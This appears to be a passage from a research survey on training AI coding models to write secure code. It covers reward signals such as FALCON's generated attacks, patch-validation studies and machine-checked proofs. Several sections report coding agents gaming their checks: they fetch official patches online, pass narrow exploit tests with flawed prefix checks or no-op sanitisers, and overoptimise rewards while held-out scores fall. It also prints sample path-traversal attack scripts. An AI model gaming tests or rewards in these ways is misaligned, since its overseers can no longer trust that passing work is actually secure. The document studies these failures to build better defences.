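| Training | AutoBaxBench: functional | AutoBaxBench: joint | PatchEval-Gen: functional | PatchEval-Gen: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.7% | 18.5% | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, secure solutions only | 48.1% | 27.9% | 62.0% | 9.3% |
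| Imitation, coding examples only | 43.4% | 24.1% | 54.7% | 10.0% |
| Imitation, all four kinds of work | 47.7% | 32.2% | 62.0% | 12.7% |
| The same, then test reward | 51.0% | 33.9% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| The same, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 60.0% | 15.3% |

On AutoBaxBench, the joint pass rate rose by 15.4 points, and 13.7 of those came from imitation, before the model had received any reward. The reward added the other 1.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of the imitation model (2.0 points).

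That small gain also seems to have come from the model writing more working programs. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 55% in the original model to 68% after imitation, then stayed about the same, at 67%, after reinforcement learning. This is what one would expect when insecure code earns half credit.

Real projects were harder. On PatchEval-Gen's 100 test tasks, the rise from 13.3% to 14.0% with the reward is less than one task. Hints gained two tasks, but the original model's results already varied by about one and a half tasks between runs. Every version of the imitation stage lowered the joint pass rate.

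SecureVibe describes these test tasks as held out, but that may be true only of the imitation stage. According to the appendix, the later stages used 100 PatchEval-Gen and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks for training, the same numbers as in the two test sets. If these are the same tasks, the last two rows of the table show results on tasks the model had already trained on, and the true gains from those stages may be even smaller.

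### Transfer to other benchmarks

SusVibes and BaxBench give a cleaner test, since neither supplied any training tasks. The best version of the model raised the joint pass rate on BaxBench by 6.9 points. Wang and colleagues also reported joint pass rates for the tasks with weakness types that never occur in the training collections:

| Training | SusVibes (78 tasks) | BaxBench (140 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
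| None | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| Imitation | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Imitation, then test reward | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| Imitation, then hints | 19.2% | 13.6% |

With hints, the model solved 15 of the 78 SusVibes tasks instead of 6, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.012). On BaxBench, adding hints to imitation did not increase the number of tasks solved, while the reward increased it by six. This matches the researchers' explanation that rewards work when the model succeeds fairly often and hints help when it rarely does.

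"Unseen" here means only that the CWE number is new, and the mistake itself may still be of a familiar kind. SecureVibe notes that dangerous uploads resemble path traversal, which the model had practised a great deal. The benchmarks are also closely related, because PatchEval-Gen copies the SusVibes method and AutoBaxBench follows the BaxBench format.

Security training didn't reduce the model's general ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the original model solved 60.9%. The trained versions solved 65.0% after imitation, 63.4% with the reward and 64.7% with hints.

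### Agents that looked up the repair

A footnote in the paper reports that the agent often searched online for the original patches while working on SusVibes tasks, so Wang and colleagues banned online retrieval through git during evaluation. The footnote doesn't mention a ban during training. Searching for patches is a problem for any task built from a public vulnerability, because rewarding an agent for a patch it found online trains it to look patches up.

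*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) includes traces of agents looking up existing fixes. One agent had to repair a flaw in a Go library that reads compressed files. Its first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, the last of which fetched the official fix, and its final message cited the page it had used. Another agent searched the project's full history, which was still in the project folder, for an earlier, related bug. It found the same kind of change and copied it almost line for line. A human developer would do the same, so the fault is in the task, which left these fixes available.

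An agent that can run commands can download the fix even with its search tool turned off, and cutting the network doesn't remove what the model already remembers. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' repairs of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities with the developers' own. On average, 25% were nearly identical, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the relevant piece of code and had no tools. The researchers can't see the models' training data, so they treat the similarity as a warning sign of memorisation.

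### What one exploit proves

Suppose the security test for `unpack` sends an archive with an entry named `../settings.py` and checks that the settings file hasn't changed. A model might pass it by adding this check before it creates any folders or writes the file:

```python
root = os.path.abspath(folder)
if not os.path.abspath(target).startswith(root):
    raise ValueError(entry.name)
```

The path /srv/app/settings.py doesn't begin with /srv/app/uploads, so the function rejects it. But /srv/app/uploads_old/report.txt does begin that way, so an attacker can write into a neighbouring folder by naming an entry `../uploads_old/report.txt`. The check compares characters and ignores where a folder's name ends. Adding a slash to the end of `root` fixes this, but the version without the slash passes the test and would receive the full reward of 1.

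Human developers have made this mistake. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. The library's developers added such a check in 2016 and corrected it in 2025.

Passing the test shows only that this attack no longer has the effect the test checks for. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes replaying an exploit as complete but not sound, meaning correct repairs pass, but so do some incorrect ones.

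Several groups have measured how many. They took repairs that had passed the usual checks and examined them more strictly.

| Study | What the repairs had passed | Stricter check | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 209 vulnerabilities | Exploit and existing tests | Tests that the developers added with the official repair | Over 40% |
| Le, Shi and Xing, 112 bugs | Exploit | The same kind of tests | 33% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
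| Shen and colleagues, 213 tasks | Exploit | Related attacks, normal inputs and unit tests | About 45% (average of 11 agents) |
| Zhang and colleagues, AI Cyber Challenge | All automatic checks | Review by hand | 38% and 46% (two agents) |

The stricter checks look for flaws that remain open by another route and for repairs that break something the program should do. PHP's `range` function, which produces lists of numbers or letters, shows the second fault. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that PHP gives each type of value a code, such as 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for an array. To recognise two pieces of text, `range` checked whether the two values' codes added up to at least 12. The codes for a decimal number and an array also add up to 12, so PHP treated them as text and crashed.

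The developers changed the function to look at each code separately. An automated repair tool added a check that raises an error unless both values are text. Both versions stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` is a valid call that should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, and the tool's version rejects it. The developers had added a test for this call.

A secure repair can fail such a test because it differs from the developers' design, so the figures in the first two rows aren't counts of open vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues measured the two faults separately. Their best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original exploit in 97.2% of tasks. It also stopped a set of related attacks in 81.7%, so about one in six of the repairs that stopped the original exploit could still be attacked. In 59.2% of tasks, it stopped all of these attacks and the program still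 behaved correctly on normal inputs. Another agent stopped a crash by deleting the whole block of code that read details of encrypted connections.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand the patches that two agents had written for the competition's vulnerabilities. One wrong patch, to a program's code for unpacking archives, was supposed to check that links stayed inside the folder. But it rewrote relative links as absolute ones, and the functional tests didn't detect this. Excluding one system that filtered its patches very strictly, the two competition systems with the most accurate patches still got 16% and 21% of them wrong.

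Stronger models don't close the gap quickly. Across the three generations of Claude that Le, Shi and Xing tested, the share of bugs whose exploit no longer worked rose from 78% to 90%, and the share whose repair passed the developers' tests rose from 44% to 61%. The projects' older tests hardly distinguished good repairs from bad, since 95% to 97% of repairs passed them. Le, Shi and Xing warn that each false pass used in training teaches a model to write more repairs of that kind.

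These percentages don't apply directly to SecureVibe. The repair agents usually had the exploit or a crash report, so they could block only that attack. SecureVibe's agent writes a feature without seeing the test, so it is less likely to produce a narrow defence by accident. Reinforcement learning weakens this protection because it repeatedly rewards whatever passes the same tests, and because the most detailed hints describe the attack.

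Tests made from official repairs also miss any attack that the repair itself misses, because benchmark builders keep only tests that the repaired program passes. Iranmanesh and colleagues found at least one such attack for 40 of 101 vulnerabilities. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites earlier work in which about 7% of security patches did not fully fix their target and another 5% introduced new flaws.

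After each repair stopped the first exploit, Iranmanesh and colleagues also had an agent look for another. It found one in 41 of 101 runs. They treat this 41% as an upper limit because the agents used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and because they didn't check automatically that each new exploit differed in substance from the old one. When the repairing agent fixed the new vulnerability, the attacking agent succeeded again in 37% of second attempts, and in about half of the few runs that went further.

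## Generated attacks as a reward: FALCON

Public vulnerabilities come with attacks, but only for mistakes that people have already reported. FALCON, which Le and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a language model to write new attacks against each program the coding model produces. FALCON runs these attacks, and the program loses its security reward only if one visibly works. Trainers had long run code to reward it for working, but seldom to reward it for being secure. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), running code rarely gives a reliable signal about vulnerabilities, so researchers had relied on labelled examples, similarity to a reference repair, or learned judges.

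### Fuzzing and memory-error detectors

Security engineers have used fuzzing to attack programs automatically for decades. Fuzzers typically look for crashes, but many memory errors don't cause one. For example, a C program that reads one byte past the end of a block usually just gets whatever is stored there. AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers presented in 2012, detects such errors by adding a check to each memory access and surrounding each block with forbidden zones, so a stray read or write stops the program immediately. When the two are used together, the fuzzer generates the attacks and AddressSanitizer serves as the test oracle.

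This combination finds many bugs. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes how Google used its data centres to fuzz FFmpeg, a library that decodes audio and video in most browsers and phones. PiunikaWeb (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in the same library. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw.

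Researchers disagree about how much evidence of security a clean fuzzing run provides. *STADS* (2018) uses methods from ecology to estimate the chance that the next input will reach a part of the program that no earlier input has reached. That chance is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new vulnerability, much like the 3/n rule. But the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can produce. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android flaw that appears only when the battery is low, which a fuzzer that can't send battery events will never find. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that even 300 hours without a finding provide little or no evidence about how many vulnerabilities remain.

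FALCON keeps the basic design of fuzzing, but a language model that has read the code picks the inputs, and the oracle checks for more than crashes.

### From attack script to verdict

FALCON first lists the functions, methods and classes that the coding model has changed. For each one, an attacker model reads the task description and the new code and writes 5 to 10 attack scripts, which Le and colleagues call probes. Its instructions forbid it to state an expected result or to judge whether the program is secure, and it can't see the project's tests. A simplified probe for `unpack` might look like this:

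```python
import io, json, tarfile, tempfile
from pathlib import Path
from app import unpack

root = Path(tempfile.mkdtemp())
(root / "uploads").mkdir()
settings = root / "settings.py"
settings.write_text("FALCON_CANARY_1")       # 15 bytes

attack = b"pass"                             # 4 bytes
entry = tarfile.TarInfo("../settings.py")
entry.size = len(attack)
with tarfile.open(root / "attack.tar", "w") as tar:
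    tar.addfile(entry, io.BytesIO(attack))

unpack(root / "attack.tar", root / "uploads")
print("FALCON_OBSERVATION:" + json.dumps(
    {"entry": entry.name, "before": 15,
     "after": settings.stat().st_size}))
```

The script plants a settings file with a recognisable text, builds an archive that tries to overwrite it, and calls the function. With the original `unpack`, the file shrinks from 15 bytes to 4, while with a sound version it stays at 15, but the script does not specify which outcome is right. A real probe would also catch and record any error the function raises.

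A probe can also produce a violation that the program didn't cause. It might define its own function named `unpack`, or write to the settings file a second time and then report the change. FALCON checks the text of each probe against nine rules before running it, and rejects those that replace the target or carry out the forbidden operation themselves. Three more rules check the recorded run for evidence that the target function ran and caused the reported behaviour. On SusVibes, these rules rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, most of them after the run.

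Each probe runs in its own process in a sandbox. Files are real, but the sandbox intercepts network calls and commands that would start other programs, and records their arguments. The result is a trace, which lists the input, the return value, any errors, the side effects, and which function caused them. FALCON judges the trace in three stages:

1. If the program crashed with a memory error, the verdict is insecure.
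2. Otherwise, 21 fixed detectors look for signs of particular weaknesses. The one for path traversal fires when the target reads or writes a planted file outside its folder, including through an archive entry, so it would catch `unpack`. If no detector fires, another set of fixed rules clears traces that show only harmless behaviour.
3. A language model judges whatever is left. It sees the trace and the task description but not the source code.

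A single insecure trace makes the whole program insecure. If no probe passed the checks, FALCON returns "no evidence" instead of "secure".

This arrangement makes each model's job easier. The attacker has to think of an attack but doesn't have to know the correct output. The judge looks at one run that has already happened, while a judge of source code has to consider every possible run.

### Four kinds of feedback

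Le and colleagues first used FALCON to help a model revise its code, without training the model. They tested this on CWEval, a 2025 benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages, each with tests for both function and security. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a program for each task and revised it over five rounds, using feedback from one of four sources. When the source was FALCON, the model received each successful probe, the trace, and the reason for the verdict. None of the four sources had access to CWEval's tests, so the tests were held out.

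| Source of feedback | Rise in the share of programs it considers secure | Change in held-out joint pass rate | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points | +30 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points | +8 |
| Model judging the source code | +16.0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks with expected answers written by a model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points | −2 |

FALCON raised the joint pass rate from 61.3% to 86.6%. By the source-code judge's assessment, the model improved steadily, but the total number of tasks it solved stayed the same. It solved six more Python tasks than at the start, but four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go.

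The last row shows what can go wrong when the attacker is also asked for expected answers. If an expected answer is wrong, the coding model is told that correct code is faulty and may break it. Models often get such answers wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tests that language models had written to close loopholes in training tasks, and found that 61.9% of them failed on the correct solution.

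Results were similar on the 98 tasks of SecCodeBench-V2. FALCON raised the joint pass rates of three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 22.5 to 24 points, mostly in the first two rounds. On CWEval, the smallest of the three ended up ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus had one attempt at each task, while the smaller model had five rounds and help from an attacker. A fairer test, like Kadam's, would let Opus use the same amount of computing on extra attempts.

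### What a pass from each judge is worth

To measure the accuracy of the judging stages, Le and colleagues ran CWEval's own tests, for which the right verdict is known, on code from three models. They also got verdicts on the same cases from CodeQL and several language models.

| Judge | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON, crash check only | 68.3% | 2.2% |
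| FALCON, crash check and detectors | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| FALCON, all stages, with GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the trace | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% |

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 750 are insecure, roughly the proportion among working solutions in SusVibes. Suppose also that the error rates above, which apply to single tests, carry over to whole programs. The GPT-5.2 judge that reads source code misses 28.05% of the insecure programs, or about 210, and passes 49.57% of the secure ones, or about 124. So it passes 334 programs, of which 63% are insecure. CodeQL passes about 498 insecure programs and 205 secure ones, so 71% of its passes are insecure. Rewarding every program that CodeQL passed would barely favor secure programs, since 75% of the programs were insecure to begin with.

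By the same calculation, only 7% of the programs passed by FALCON's fixed rules would be insecure. That figure is too low for normal use, where the attacker has to find attacks that work. In this measurement, the rules were given CWEval's tests, which include working attacks. The next table repeats the calculation for attackers who find a working attack on only some of the insecure programs.

| Share of insecure programs that the attacker can break | Share of passed programs that are insecure |
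|---|---|
| 100% | 7% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 20% | 71% |

If the attacker breaks half of the insecure programs, passing FALCON is about as strong evidence that a program is secure as passing the source-code judge. If it breaks 20%, passing FALCON is no stronger evidence than passing CodeQL.

FALCON is more reliable when it fails a program than when it passes one. If the attacker breaks half of the insecure programs, about 98% of the programs that FALCON flags are insecure, compared with 85% for CodeQL and 81% for the source-code judge. A coding model that receives FALCON's feedback is therefore nearly always repairing a real fault.

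FALCON is also cheaper than it sounds. Le and colleagues report that judging source code with GPT-5.2 costs $1.227 per example, against $0.085 for FALCON's three stages. These can't be per-example costs, because a source-code verdict uses about 1,600 tokens, which would make the price nearly $800 per million tokens. They look like totals for the whole benchmark. The ratio of about 14 to 1 still holds, though it leaves out the cost of writing and running the probes.

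### Six rewards in training

For the reinforcement-learning experiment, Le and colleagues reused REAL's SecCodePLT+ tasks. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder using GRPO with groups of eight programs. The functional half of the reward stayed the same, while the security half came from REAL's data-tracing analyser, a learned scorer called SecCodePRM, FALCON, or the average of two of these. They trained each combination three times and graded the results with the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which none of the rewards used.

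| Security reward | Held-out joint pass rate, 3B model | Held-out joint pass rate, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six models steadily raised their own training reward, so that measure alone would have made all six look successful. At 3 billion parameters, however, the models trained on REAL alone and on SecCodePRM alone eventually scored lower on held-out tasks while their rewards kept rising, which is the pattern of reward overoptimisation. At 7 billion parameters, FALCON scored 11.6 points higher than REAL, a difference of about 19 of the 164 test tasks.

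The models whose reward included FALCON also stayed closer to the original model, as measured by the change in their output probabilities. In terms of the formula from Gao and colleagues, they achieved a larger gain at a smaller distance from the original model.

REAL's 57.1% at 7 billion parameters is a useful check on the 62% that Yao and colleagues reported using REAL's own detector to judge security. The two experiments used different training algorithms, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the detector inflated the score.

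### Why two weak rewards did not help each other

Averaging several judges should cancel some of their mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much. If each of J judges makes errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging two judges' scores gives an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where σ² is each judge's error variance and ρ is the correlation between their errors. This halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but removes only a tenth of it if ρ is 0.8. Adding more judges doesn't help much either, because the variance never falls below ρσ². Training then favours the programs on which the remaining error is largest.

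A version of `unpack` might pass file names through a `sanitize` function that does nothing. An analyser and a learned scorer may both give this program a 1, the same as a sound version, so training on their average can't distinguish the two. If a probe overwrites the settings file, FALCON scores the program 0. Averaging that with a 1 from either of the other scorers gives a security score of 0.5. Security counts for half of the reward, so the vulnerable program's reward is 0.25 lower than the sound version's.

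Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as the result of running the program. Experiments with other kinds of text are consistent with this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that using groups of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't end it, because the models in a group made similar mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a panel of models to grade a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The panel's score kept rising late in training while the share of correct answers fell.

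This explanation fits the results of Le and colleagues, though they didn't measure how strongly the errors of REAL and SecCodePRM are correlated. It also accounts for the gains from adding either one to FALCON, since a score based on the source code can penalise a flaw that no probe triggered, and FALCON can penalise a flaw that looks harmless in the source. REAL helped more with the 3-billion-parameter model, and SecCodePRM helped more with the 7-billion-parameter one.

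### Programs that no attack breaks

During training, a program loses its security reward only if it crashes or a fixed detector flags it, so it receives the full reward even if no probe produced usable evidence. Le and colleagues chose this rule because false alarms would repeatedly penalize correct code and teach the model to write over-cautious programs that do less. As a result, an insecure program that the attacker failed to break gets the same security reward as a secure one.

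The attacker used in training was weak. Writing new probes for every program would have taken too much compute, so a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote one set per task in advance, based on solutions the coding model had produced before this training. Training reused those probes in all 50 passes over the tasks. If a task's probes miss a flaw, the security score can't penalize it in any pass.

Stored probes also can't adapt to mistakes that appear only later in training. Suppose the untrained model always writes `unpack` without any check, and the attacker writes a probe with the entry `../settings.py`. During training, the model learns the faulty prefix check described earlier, which blocks this probe but not `../uploads_old/report.txt`. None of the programs given to the attacker had such a check, so nothing prompted it to try that name. Le and colleagues acknowledge that stored probes may encourage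 this kind of specialisation.

A separate experiment in the FALCON paper measured how much the attacker matters, using CWEval programs written by GPT-5.4. The table shows the share of the 119 tasks for which FALCON flagged at least one probe.

| Probes requested per task | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 16.0% | 20.2% |
| 2–5 | 14.3% | 22.7% | 26.1% | 26.9% |
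| 5–10 | 16.8% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 36.1% |
| 10–20 | 16.8% | 31.9% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

GPT-5.4 found twice as much with 10 to 20 probes as with one, and its results were still rising at the largest budget. The smallest attacker, with about 20 billion parameters, barely improved with extra attempts, and the model that wrote the training probes is smaller still, at 8 billion. Telling GPT-5.4 which weakness to look for didn't help (it succeeded 26.1% of the time with the hint and 26.9% without), but naming a wrong one cut its success to 16.8%.

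Some of the increase may be false alarms, which become more likely with more probes. FALCON wrongly flags about 2.7% of harmless traces. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 14.7 probes at the largest budget, and if the errors were independent, a secure program facing that many would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. With seven probes and only the fixed rules, as in training, the chance would be about 15%. The true figures are probably lower because errors tend to cluster on the same programs, but the rule meant to protect correct code still becomes less effective as the attacker writes more probes.

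A stronger attacker doesn't remove the underlying limit. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair software with undisclosed vulnerabilities. Another exploit worked in 92 of the 524 testing periods in which a defender had already stopped the original one. Many of these periods came from the same sessions or covered unfinished repairs, so this isn't a general failure rate.

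The detectors cover 33 numbered types of weakness, including path traversal, SQL injection and the use of broken ciphers, but none covers predictable random numbers, reused nonces or secrets that leak through running time. A probe could encrypt the same message twice and record both results, and the model judge might detect that they match, but training does not use that judge. Debian's seeding function, the division in Kyber and the program with the constant nonce would therefore all have earned the full security reward unless they triggered some other detector.

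The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024, and the versions trained here, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, are tiny by late-2026 standards. A more capable model might write secure code more readily when prompted or trained to, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when reminded in LSCBench. It might also find more ways to satisfy a fixed set of probes. This experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

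### Smaller gains on whole projects

In an experiment without training, Le and colleagues also built FALCON into three agent programs and ran them on SusVibes. Before accepting a solution, FALCON attacked the changed code and returned any violation to the agent, up to five times per task.

| Model | Joint pass rate without FALCON | With FALCON | Change in functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.4% | 17.2% | +2.5 points |
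| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 25.3% | +2.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 22.2% | +1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.8% | 24.9% | +0.7 points |

Every model improved, and the repairs rarely broke anything. But a gain of five points on 186 tasks is only nine more tasks, and about 64% of GPT-5.4's working solutions were still insecure with FALCON. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, went from 28.5% to 32.8%.

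The contrast with CWEval, where the same method gained about 25 points, probably has several causes. A CWEval solution takes about ten lines in one file, while the reference solution for a SusVibes task averages 172 lines and may involve several files. An attack may need a logged-in user, a database in a certain state or several requests in the right order, and the attacker has to set all this up in a short script. The same model also played the coding agent, the attacker and the judge, so its attacks were unlikely to test for a danger it had missed when writing the feature.

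### Training the attacker too

Le and colleagues leave to future work the regular renewal of the probes and the use of attackers that adapt during training. Evidence from ordinary coding tasks suggests that renewal would help. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared strengthening a task's tests before training with repairing them during training, whenever a model found a way to pass without solving the task. Over 20 experiments, repair during training reduced the rate of these false successes from 36.9% to 0.06% and raised a held-out success measure from 21.7% to 46.7%. It did better than strengthening the tests beforehand, which missed loopholes that only a more skilled model would find.

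*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other, rewarding one for writing code that passes tests and the other for writing tests that the code fails. The models are separate because a single model can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests for itself. The coding model is also retested on tests it failed earlier, so that old mistakes don't return. This worked at least as well as training on human-written tests. The method covers only functional requirements, and it relies on a known correct solution to supply the right answer to each test. A security version would need a different oracle, and FALCON's fixed rules might serve as one.

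*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to security, but trained a code reviewer instead of a code writer. An attacker makes a requested change to a real web application and hides a weakness in it. The attacker earns a reward only if the changed program builds, passes its tests and completes the task, a real exploit works against it, and the reviewers miss the weakness. The reviewer earns a reward for telling such changes apart from harmless ones. On four applications it had not trained on, the reviewer reached 64.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Against an attacker that stopped learning, it reached 60.8%.

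An improving attacker therefore added four points but didn't widen the range of weaknesses. Pahwa and colleagues had to choose the types of weakness in advance and provide a working exploit for each, and an exploit confirms only its own type. The attacker learned to hide those weaknesses better but got no reward for discovering new types.

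## Machine-checked proof: cryptographic software in Ada/SPARK

FALCON can show that a program is insecure by breaking it, but a program may survive only because the attacks were weak. Machine-checked proof needs no attacks, and a successful proof covers every input. It used to take so much expert labour that it was practical for few projects, but AI agents can now write both code and proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents at secunet, a German security company, wrote and proved a collection of cryptographic and network software, and which mistakes the proofs missed.

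### How a proof covers every input

A contract is a formal description of a function. Its precondition lists what callers must ensure before the call, and its postcondition lists what is true afterwards. A verifier combines the contract with the code to produce mathematical statements called proof obligations, and automatic solvers try to prove each one. If all the obligations are true, the code meets its contract.

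Ho and colleagues, who verified Microsoft's ML-KEM code, found a flaw this way in a Rust version of FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers. Like Kyber, FrodoKEM compares the re-encrypted message with the ciphertext it received. This Python version of the comparison does the same arithmetic on two arrays of 16-bit numbers:

```python
def equal(a, b):
    diff = 0
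    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        diff |= x ^ y
    return ((diff - 1) % 2**32 >> 8) % 256
```

The contract requires two arrays of equal length. The result must be 255 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The loop collects in `diff` every bit in which some pair of numbers differs. The last line subtracts 1, drops the last eight binary digits and keeps the next eight. If `diff` is 0, the subtraction wraps round to a number whose binary digits are all ones, so the result is 255.

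Arrays can have any length, so nobody can test them all. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that `diff` is zero exactly when all the pairs compared so far are equal. This is true at the start, when the loop has compared nothing. If it is true before one pass, it is true before the next, so it is true at the end, however long the arrays are.

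What remains is a statement about a single number d, the final value of `diff`:

⌊(d − 1) / 256⌋ mod 256 = 0 for every d from 1 to 65,535

This holds up to d = 256 but is false for larger values: d = 257 gives 1, and d = 65,535 gives 255, the answer for identical arrays. Two long arrays of unrelated numbers will almost certainly differ somewhere in every bit position, so `diff` is 65,535 and the function reports a match. A known-answer test with a valid ciphertext would pass because the arrays are identical. A test that changes the lowest bit of one number would also pass, because `diff` is then 1. Dropping sixteen bits instead of eight makes the statement true, and the verifier then accepts the function.

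Rice's theorem still applies, so verifiers reject any program they can't prove correct. A correct program may fail verification until someone supplies a better invariant, but a program that passes meets its contract on every input unless the verifier has a bug.

### A contract for the archive function

In an informal notation, a contract for `unpack` might look like this:

```
unpack(archive, folder)
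  requires  folder exists and contains no symbolic links
  ensures   for every path p outside folder:
                disk(p) is unchanged
  ensures   if every entry's path lies inside folder:
                every file in the archive is now in folder
```

The first postcondition is the negative requirement. It covers every path on the disk, so the author doesn't have to list the ways to escape the folder. The second postcondition rules out a program that does nothing. The table shows which versions of `unpack` a verifier would accept under this contract and three variations of it.

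| Contract | Original, leaks | Sound version | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No postconditions | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| First postcondition only | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both postconditions | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Both, with a precondition that no entry leads outside | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

The original function can be proved safe under the last contract, because the contract requires the caller to rule out dangerous archives. If the caller is also verified code, its author has to prove that the archive is harmless, but nobody checks this if the caller is an unverified web server.

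The third contract also depends on how its terms are defined. If the author defines "inside the folder" as "begins with the folder's path", then /srv/app/uploads_old/report.txt counts as inside, and the verifier accepts the same faulty prefix check that could pass a test like SecureVibe's. If `disk(p)` covers only the contents of files, the contract allows a program to create empty folders anywhere, as Python's archive library did until August 2026.

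### What the agents at secunet proved

Philipp's two agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote in SPARK, the part of the programming language Ada that is designed for formal analysis. An agent wrote tests, contracts and code, ran the SPARK verifier GNATprove, and used its error messages to fix problems. It also kept a file of advice on writing provable code and updated it after each project. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for these modules.

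The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, and GNATprove's solvers or an interactive prover proved all of them. What they established differs greatly between modules:

| Module | What the proofs establish | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES, X25519 key agreement | Correct results | Published test vectors |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM and two other post-quantum schemes | No run-time errors | Published test vectors |
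| TLS 1.3, IKEv2 and SSH connections | No run-time errors | Connections to other programs |
| Certificate authority | Correct parsing, otherwise no run-time errors | Unit tests |
| Hash map (a lookup table) | Correct results | Unit tests |

Run-time errors here are arithmetic overflow, access outside an array and the use of uninitialised data. Ruling them out on every input is valuable because many attacks on C programs start with such an error. But a module without run-time errors may still compute the wrong answer, and Philipp did not prove any protocol correct or secure.

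The headline count also includes 5,039 obligations for the hash map. A human wrote the hash map and its contracts. It has about 2.8 obligations per line of code, compared with 0.3 for the SSH module, which suggests how much more work it takes to prove that results are correct.

Philipp estimates, from FrodoKEM alone, that verifying the software by hand would have taken 20 to 40 times as much labour as supervising the agents. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable implementation and prove that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, a factor of 40, or 20 if review and preparing the advice file are counted. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. An experienced developer would presumably have been faster, and neither version was proved to give correct results.

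### Defects that survived the proofs

The first defect appeared in FrodoKEM. Its smallest version encodes a 128-bit message in 64 numbers, two bits in each. The larger versions have 192-bit and 256-bit messages, so they need three and four bits per number, but the agent's encoder always used two. No array access went out of bounds and no number overflowed, so every proof obligation held. The code also passed the published test vectors for the smallest version, and only those for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

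In the SSH module, which encrypts remote logins, each encryption key should be

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session number)

where ‖ joins pieces of data, K is the secret the two computers have agreed on, H is a hash of their opening exchange, and X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. The agent swapped H and X. All the proofs went through, because no contract specified the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login, also appeared to succeed, since it depends only on H. Then the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense.

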